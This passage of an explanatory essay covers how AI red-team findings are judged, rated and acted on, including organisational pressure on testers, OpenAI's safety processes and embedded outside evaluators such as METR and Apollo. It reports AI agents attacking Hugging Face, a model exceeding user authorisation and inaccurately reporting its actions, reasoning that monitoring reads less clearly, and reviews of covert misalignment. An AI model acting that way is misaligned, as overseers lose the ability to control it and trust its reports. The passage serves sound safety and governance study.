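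In the mental health audit that used Claude Opus 4.5, the automated ratings correlated better with individual clinicians' ratings (0.49) than the clinicians' ratings did with one another's (0.41). Human ratings vary for many reasons, so a more consistent rater can correlate better with each clinician even if it is right no more often. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an automated judge matched two experts on 78% to 87% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

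AI judges showed a clearer bias towards leniency on medical advice. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed details from patients' questions and checked whether chatbots noticed that something was missing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judges, approved 66% to 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The judges also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model seemed safest. The sample was small, and some of the shortened questions were still answerable, but the task resembles judging the wedding meal plan, where the chatbot should have asked about the user's health before answering.

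*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are better at identifying explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study measured how consistent the judges were with themselves and one another, but did not use human labels to check which were right.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In one test, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful replies, and Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed about three. Schwinn and colleagues found that their four judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were consistently wrong. Averaging can also hide one judge's serious error. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that one leading model rated a dangerous reply to a user who had the means of self-harm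 at hand as exemplary, and that the usual practice of averaging judges blended this leniency into the final score. That paper used a single psychologist as its reference, and it promotes a competing judge.

Stronger models may miss the same harms. In an audit by Lee and colleagues, people found ten harmful replies that Jev had passed with high confidence, and the leading language models caught at most one of them. These were unusually hard cases, selected because software had already missed them, so the result is weak evidence of how much harm such models catch overall. But it shows that sending doubtful verdicts to a better judge can't fix errors the first judge makes with high confidence.

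To find these errors, people have to read outputs that the software has passed, sometimes a lot of them. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges passed 918 replies. At most three of those were successful attacks by the human labels, because Llama Guard 3, one of the judges, missed only three in total. At that rate, a person would have to read about 900 passed replies to have a 95% chance of finding one. They would have less to read if they concentrated on subjects where judges are known to be weak, such as polite and plausible advice.

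## What a company does with a finding

After a person or program labels an output harmful, someone at the company has to decide how much it matters. The finding goes to the people who built the system, who may dispute it. If they agree with it, the company can repair the system, accept the risk or hold back the release. The tester who found the problem seldom makes these decisions.

### Rating the severity

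A severity rating usually combines how bad a harm is with how often it is likely to happen. For the wedding meal plan, a red team could estimate how many people would fall ill each month:

$$\text{people harmed} = N \times q \times v \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who ask the chatbot for a diet plan each month, $q$ is the chance that it recommends far too little food, $v$ is the share of those people who have had an eating disorder, and $f$ is the share of that group who follow the plan and relapse. If $N$ is 500,000, $q$ is 2%, $v$ is 5% and $f$ is 10%, the estimate is 50 people a month.

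These numbers are invented, but a real company would also have to guess some of them. It can count the requests and measure the failure rate by repeating the test, but it probably has no data on what share of vulnerable users follow such advice. If the blue team puts that share at 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls to five people a month, and more red-teaming can't show which guess is right. The finding's priority then depends on whose guess the company uses. A manager who looked only at the 2% failure rate might dismiss the problem as rare.

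For dangers such as large-scale hacking, a company may rate what a model can do instead of estimating how often harm will occur. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the Astra model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

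Thresholds leave less room for argument after a test, because staff know beforehand what each rating requires. They still have to judge when they have minimised a risk "sufficiently". OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as being for the most serious risks, so a dangerous diet plan would presumably go through another process.

### Bosses who want the blue team to win

A blue team can have good reasons to dispute a finding, such as evidence that the failure happens only under unrealistic conditions or that the obvious repair would break something useful. *Organization Matters*, by Ren, Cheon and Li, describes worse reasons. They interviewed 17 people in China who carry out, manage or study red-teaming, whom they found through professional and social networks and suggestions from early participants. The first two interviews were trials, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes.

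The researchers use the term "organizational resistance" for a company's refusal to make the changes that a serious finding requires. Late testing is one of the main causes. Eleven participants said red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and delays the launch.

One tester from an outsourcing firm recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss "had already subtly hinted that we needed to let the blue team win", meaning the defenders, to avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester worked on weather-forecasting software. When his team got it to produce fake disaster warnings, managers thought the results might be good for promotion on social media. When the team then showed that it could interfere with the forecasting system itself, and that the defenders had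 no way to fix the flaw, the managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

A tester who takes such a hint may give up early or call a doubtful output safe, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Testers had more support when someone outside the company could block the release. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up said its early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. It was a running joke that her red team and the product director were "always on opposing sides", but the director couldn't waive Apple's rules. Many of her tests concerned heavy traffic and weak connections rather than harmful content. When a company tests for harmful advice, there may be no outsider who can block the release.

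Testers could also argue more effectively if they knew more about users. Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were trying to protect and got vague answers, such as teenagers or people who easily believe others. Few drew on user research, though one had learned from a survey that older people who received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again. A red team with similar evidence about dieters could defend its estimate of $f$ against a blue team that preferred a lower one.

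### Doing just enough for the regulator

A company can also admit a harm but deal with only as much of it as the authorities require. Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy". An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor online opinion. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list for a bot that comments on users' posts and discussed only the words on it.

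Lists like these make judging quick and consistent, but they leave testers almost no room to use their own judgement. The wedding meal plan would pass unless it contained a restricted word. The government project also had public affairs professionals look for content that conflicted with official ideology, so "harm" there seems to have included harm to the state as well as to users.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said it put shareholders first because safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single the company out. The engineer said it aimed to be "the second least" compliant company, because the safest one would sacrifice customer experience.

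This is a decision to accept risk, but the company bases it on its rivals' behaviour rather than on what might happen to its customers. The policy sets no minimum standard, because if the least compliant company cuts its testing, the next one can do the same and keep its rank.

Other companies in the study did more than the rules required. The makers of an AI therapy app contacted test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. A product manager in school education wanted his team to also test for misleading content. His company usually called such content "not good" rather than "harmful", but he thought young pupils still needed protection from it.

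### Testers who know the defences too well

Red teams may also find little because of their own habits, which the researchers call "organizational inertia". One participant thought that testers who knew how developers had trained a model looked for the bugs that the training suggested, became less creative and fell into the blue team's traps. The same inside knowledge also helps salaried testers recognise a real weakness.

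A manager on another project told testers to use their imagination and avoid any method already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed it. This instruction encourages variety, but nobody on the red team was allowed to check whether the engineers had made those fixes. Even fixed weaknesses can return when developers retrain a model. OpenAI, by contrast, repeats old tests on new versions, which is called regression testing. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it retried attacks that had worked in earlier rounds and also ran new ones.

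Experts can also narrow a test. Psychologists advised the team behind the therapy app, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed people when an AI system asked the questions. The team shortened the questionnaires because users with possible psychological problems often grew impatient. The psychologists may have been right about the questionnaires but unable to predict how people would react to a chatbot that used them.

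### Junior testers and senior engineers

In many companies in the study, the same people looked for failures and proposed repairs. Where a separate blue team proposed the repairs, the red team often had lower status. On one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. One tester said that being outnumbered put his side under social pressure, and that his boss had hinted they shouldn't be too harsh. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who reports a dangerous output may need to convince several engineers who can affect her chances of a permanent job.

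Status also influenced who looked at the most unpleasant material. One of the two women in the study said her team was mostly male when she joined, but her company eventually gave all the testing of AI-generated pornography to women. Men who found the work distressing left or moved to other tasks, and managers regarded women as more stable and less likely to quit. When a man in another organisation raised concerns about who presented such material, colleagues dismissed his concerns as a cultural misunderstanding.

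This is one woman's account of one team, and part of it came from a colleague who had left before she arrived. The account shows that managers can assign distressing work this way, but not how often they do. The evidence on team size is mixed. Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small, but participants reported teams of four to 50 people, and the paper gives few figures for the blue teams they faced.

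### Would testers elsewhere say the same?

Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. All but two of the interviewees were men, none was over 35, more than half had less than a year's experience, and five were university researchers. The clearest accounts of bosses who wanted the blue team to win came from the two outsourced testers, who may face more pressure to please a client than a company's own staff. People who recommend one another for interviews may also share the same complaints.

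Some of the findings probably depend on the country, since few companies elsewhere would receive thousands of restricted terms from government agencies. But companies in any country face the cost of changing a finished product and the temptation to do only what the law requires.

Studies describe similar pressures on other AI workers, not necessarily red-teamers, who had to bring unwelcome news to people with more power. Ren and colleagues review a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that staff responsible for AI ethics struggled to get attention before a product launch. They also had to express ethical concerns as metrics, and reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern became a personal risk, especially for workers from marginalised groups. Widder and colleagues found that companies treated ethics work as a low-status chore and often gave it to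 women or other underrepresented staff.

Shane Jones's dispute with Microsoft over its image generator is a closer match because it began with red-teaming, but it is a single case and the public saw only part of it.

The largest AI companies may treat their red teams better. The e-commerce engineer thought that market leaders such as Microsoft were able to emphasise security, while companies trying to catch up used their limited computing power for other things. Researchers could check this by tracking findings instead of interviewing people. They could take the last 100 serious findings at each of several companies and record who rated them, how long the repairs took, and who closed the unrepaired cases.

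### What OpenAI says it does

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for its commercial success, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, adapts parts of this system to Californian and European law. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses only internally.

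OpenAI introduced stricter rules for training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

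The burden of proof is therefore on the people who want to continue, not on the testers, as it was under the Chinese bosses who hinted that the blue team should win. A default like this matters most when the evidence is unclear and everyone is in a hurry. But it works only if staff follow it, and pausing an expensive training run takes some courage even with a written rule.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspired to make these documents safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies use. It admitted that AI models would be harder to analyse as rigorously, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

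By November, safety cases were part of the procedure that the company described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public. Each stage has its own main safeguards:

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for models |
| Use by staff | Tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended, and close monitoring |
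| Public release | Protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale |

A central system can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Staged reviews address the late testing that Ren and colleagues describe. Changes are much easier to make when a reviewer objects before staff start using a model than when a reviewer objects a week before launch. But the company that wants to proceed also writes the safety case, so it chooses which harms to discuss and what evidence to present. Outside evaluators can challenge those choices if they have enough access.

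These documents describe what OpenAI intends to do, whereas Ren and colleagues report what testers remember happening, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI behaves better. A Chinese company's written policy might look equally careful, and an OpenAI tester interviewed in confidence might give a less flattering account.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended staff access to a model after finding failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company then built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access.

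### Checking that a repair works

Developers can fix a failure by retraining the model, filtering its output or changing the product around it. For the wedding meal plan, they might add a question about the user's health. They can also make the model stricter with some users, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily if the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. That approach would work better for requests about weapons than for requests about diets, because a person with an eating disorder has done nothing that would lead a company to flag her.

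Someone then has to decide whether the repair has worked. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove its cause. For example, a chatbot might learn to refuse to plan a crash diet for a wedding in four weeks, but still recommend the same food for a school reunion in five weeks. Regression tests that repeat only the original requests can't reveal this.

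New requests are a better test, but a team needs a lot of them when failures are rare. If the chatbot originally failed 2% of the time and the repair did nothing at all, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 new attempts would still be

$$(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 13\%.$$

The team would need about 230 attempts to reduce that chance to 1%. If the developers who made the repair also choose how many attempts to run, they can declare success early without being dishonest. It would be safer for the red team to choose the number and write the new requests.

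### A release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, after its own researchers had raised concerns, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

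Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The results led OpenAI to hold back a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Beaumont called the decision a delay, whereas Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, described a cancelled launch.

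The comparison with an earlier model probably made the decision easier, because customers could keep using the earlier model and it is hard to defend a new version that is less safe than the old one. But a company that checked only whether a model was worse than the last one would never have to remove a harm that both produced. For example, if every version of the chatbot produced the wedding meal plan 2% of the time, each new version would pass that check.

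Public pressure may have given the safety team more influence than usual, though it doesn't make the test results less real. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, who supported the decision, told the Science Media Centre that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

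Several commentators welcomed the outcome but objected to how OpenAI reached it. Barez wanted independent oversight, arguing that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), a journalist credited OpenAI for an apparently unilateral decision but argued that no private company should be responsible for making it. Governments sometimes intervene. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

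OpenAI had accepted a different risk when it released the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model respected restrictions better than its predecessor in the company's evaluations, but monitoring its written reasoning revealed less about its behaviour. Good test results are less reassuring if misbehaviour outside the tests has become harder to notice. OpenAI judged the model safe enough to release with its safeguards, but someone who put more weight on monitoring could have decided to wait on the same evidence.

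### The charge of security theater

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. In 2024, Feffer and Sinha wrote that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every possible risk would "verge on security theater". They accepted that red-teaming could be valuable and that companies might be doing it effectively in private.

Feffer and Sinha surveyed research and studied six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4 and the public contest at DEF CON. The organisers had different aims and often defined the harm they were looking for only vaguely. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get, so more difficult risks may have gone untested. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and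 no standard required them to report anything. Feffer and Sinha also read public comments sent to NIST, and concluded that talk of red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution.

The best reply to the charge that red-teaming is purely for show is that companies make expensive changes to their products because of the findings. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and it suspended staff access to another model until it had improved the safeguards. Anthropic used its crowdworkers' judgements from 2022 to train safer models. Defenders can add that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, so outsiders will see less than the companies do.

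This reply refutes the claim that red-teaming is only for show, but Feffer and Sinha made a weaker claim. A few successes don't prove that red-teaming catches most serious harms. Companies are also more likely to announce a problem they fixed than one they decided to ignore, and the evidence in the OpenAI cases comes mainly from OpenAI. For GPT-6.1 Astra, press reports mention evaluations of the model's behaviour but don't specify how much of the testing was red-teaming.

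The term "security theater" fits some of the Chinese cases better than any of the six that Feffer and Sinha examined. If a boss has decided that the blue team should win, the test can't provide reliable evidence about the product. A customer who later hears that the product passed red-teaming has no way of knowing that the result was decided beforehand.

Feffer and Sinha list questions that would make it harder to red-team only for show. Before the test, the organisers should state how much risk they will accept. Afterwards, they should say how they will check that a repair works, who is responsible for making it, and how others can hold that person to account. A company could answer most of these questions publicly without revealing any attacks. Answers would be especially useful for findings that the company chose not to repair, because outsiders are least likely to hear about those.

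### Testing the whole development process

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red-teaming focuses too narrowly on flaws in individual models. They propose that testers still attack the model, but also question decisions throughout its development and look for problems that arise when models, users and institutions interact.

A red team could start work on the diet chatbot before anyone built it, by asking whether it should give meal plans to strangers at all. The team could then ask whether the training data included advice from extreme-dieting forums, and whether the company planned to reward staff for longer conversations. After release, the team could check whether anyone was reading the complaints. A tester who sees only the finished chatbot can report that a meal plan is dangerous, but she may never learn that the company rejected a health question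 because it made users leave.

Ren and colleagues also want red-teaming to begin early, while the system is still changing. They expect that developers would then find testers less disruptive and that repairs would cost less. Neither paper tests these claims, though the one about cost is hard to dispute.

Earlier involvement could make inertia worse, because testers who have attended design meetings for a year may come to share the developers' assumptions and find it harder to criticise decisions they helped to make. A company could reduce this risk by using different people for the final test. Ren and colleagues suggest involving members of the public, who bring new ideas and are often freer than employees to speak up.

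A red team with a wider remit also needs more authority. The six junior testers who couldn't challenge seventeen senior engineers about a finished system would probably have been no more able to question whether to build it. OpenAI's staged reviews give safety staff several chances to object, but the reviews start only once there is a model to review. To question the original idea, a red team would need access to the executives who approve new products, and at least one of them would have to be willing to cancel a product because of what the team said.

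## Outside evaluators, their access and the law

Outside evaluators can condemn a company's product without being fired by the company, but they usually need its permission to see the evidence. For several years, AI companies mostly gave outside groups access to test models shortly before release. In September 2026 the heads of several companies called for embedded assessors, and by mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced some. The terms of these arrangements determine how much control the company keeps over the verdict.

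### What independence consists of

A company can influence outside evaluators by choosing them, paying them, limiting what they see, deciding what they test, or delaying or cutting their report. Giving up one of these powers may achieve little if the company keeps the rest. A nonprofit that took no money from the maker of the diet chatbot would never come across the wedding meal plan if its agreement covered only weapons. An evaluator free to choose its subject might find the plan, but readers couldn't judge it for themselves if the company cut the transcript from the report.

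More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on these powers. They wanted evaluators whom no AI company owns or governs, who do no other significant business with the companies, and whose pay never depends on their findings. They also wanted evaluators to have the access of highly privileged employees, speak to staff in private and reach the board directly. Under the proposed conditions, companies could redact reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. Some signatories lead evaluation groups that would benefit from more of this work, although the conditions would also restrict them.

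The letter also asks for funding that continues even when a report is unflattering. Without it, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has the same reason to be cautious as a contract worker who hopes for another project.

Control over publication can bias what the public reads even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of finding a company's safety measures inadequate. If the company commissioned all three in private and published only the kindest report, readers would see a critical one with probability

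$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%.$$

The real effect would be smaller, because evaluators who study the same evidence would tend to agree. There is no sign that any AI company has done this, but a company with a veto could do it without anyone outside knowing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued for better access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators who test only the finished model can miss harm that occurs while staff are using an earlier version. They also can't see whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model, or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo soon became an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

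In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, what it called employee-like access. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require narrow redactions. The company's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

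OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | Question | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
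| Apollo at OpenAI | Could models covertly subvert their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redaction, and conditions on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and records from that run | Redaction and delay of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own tests of alignment? | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redaction, and nothing on internal-only models |
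| Goodfire at OpenAI | What can model internals reveal about training? | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The companies chose all these evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays Transluce only the cost of computing, equipment and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

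Goodfire is the hardest to describe as independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks like contract work, and relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than \$5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Its work may still help OpenAI fix problems, but advising the developers is a different job from telling the public whether they succeeded.

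OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots".

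Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer said that her team had dropped a test because the model kept failing it, and no document recorded the decision. OpenAI could keep her statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule helps keep rumours out of the report, but it also lets the company being assessed block employees' statements that Apollo can't verify independently.

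OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Nightingale's researchers said those limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

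The other OpenAI agreements have useful protections too. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI chose. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But its public report will cover only released models, so the public won't read about anything alarming that Transluce finds in a model used only by OpenAI's staff.

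A sound judgement also takes more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reported. Repeatability is a particular problem for assessors who rely on internal records, because nobody else may see the data.

Most of these evaluators examine misbehaving models or catastrophic misuse, which leaves everyday harms such as bad diet advice to the companies' own raters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends a similar focus, starting with alignment and the monitoring, security and permissions of AI agents that companies use internally. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly. Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, although both are pilots, and Transluce plans a longer assessment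 in 2027.

### A government as evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Taxpayers fund it, so an unhappy company can't cut its budget, and its staff choose their own questions and methods. But companies give it access voluntarily. The institute is not a regulator, can't stop a release, and does not certify that models are safe.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the British institute, its US counterpart and private groups including METR and Apollo. Outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as release candidates. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left it to decide what was relevant. The British institute also publishes its own reports, so readers can compare the two accounts when both exist.

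Governments also decide what counts as harm, sometimes for political reasons. When ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its expertise in hacking and weapons is therefore little help to someone whom a chatbot insults or causes to starve. A government can also suppress findings, as US officials reportedly did with the results of the CAMLIS exercise. Public funding frees evaluators from a company's financial influence, but the interests of ministers and officials can still affect their work.

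### METR and Anthropic read the same report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or unintended behaviour. Its grounds were that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and monitoring would probably limit the harm. Claude, Anthropic's own AI system, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

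In October, three METR researchers published their own judgement of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

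This disagreement matters even though both sides reached the same verdict. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing it, inclined to cause it and able to get past the safeguards:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{inclined}) \times P(\text{not stopped}),$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. One judge might estimate 20%, 5% and 10%, and another 1%, 50% and 20%. Both arrive at 0.1%. If the next model is 90% likely to be capable and nothing else changes, the first judge's estimate rises to 0.45% and the second's to 9%. The numbers are invented, but METR's reasoning would similarly give less comfort about a more capable model.

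METR reached this judgement without employee-like access. Its reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had begun before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they couldn't search Anthropic's records to check whether the examples were typical.

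Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It allowed the harsh criticism to be published without redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions after its feedback.

METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about evidence in the spring. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

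Outside knowledge let METR judge whether Anthropic's conclusion was true separately from how well Anthropic had argued for it. A dietitian can similarly reject a chatbot's reasoning about a meal plan and still agree that the plan is safe. An evaluator with no tests of its own could only have called Anthropic's argument weak.

### What the redactions hid

In November, METR published two more judgements, made with much more access than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

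*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. That version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but they could give readers quite different impressions of how close the company was to the threshold.

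METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the speed of progress at Anthropic. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

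Readers therefore at least know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. But METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outside experts who might interpret it differently can't see it. Anthropic has a respectable reason for the redactions, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the material public.

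METR tried a broader exercise earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved the non-public information it disclosed. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that conflict-of-interest rules would disqualify an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

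METR's later findings were awkward for Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that METR's verdicts depend on friendship. They don't resolve the objection about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and a bank has no such power over its supervisors.

### American rules on red-teaming

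US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often in collaboration with developers. Its examples included "harmful or discriminatory outputs", which would cover a racist answer and, arguably, the wedding meal plan. The order did not say who should decide whether an output was harmful.

The order's reporting duty was much narrower. It applied mainly to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and it required developers to give the government the results of relevant red-team tests. Until official guidance was ready, the relevant tests were those for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. The government would have seen more findings, but developers could still run the tests and judge the results themselves. President Trump revoked the order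 on 20 January 2025.

Later federal commitments have been voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, though a company can keep that pledge while choosing the evaluator and the terms. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the pledge.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third parties were involved. A developer that used no third parties can comply by saying so. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over \$1 billion in damage, and only through certain causes, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A chatbot that pushed 50 people a month into relapse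 would not meet this definition, because each relapse would be a separate incident.

### What the EU requires

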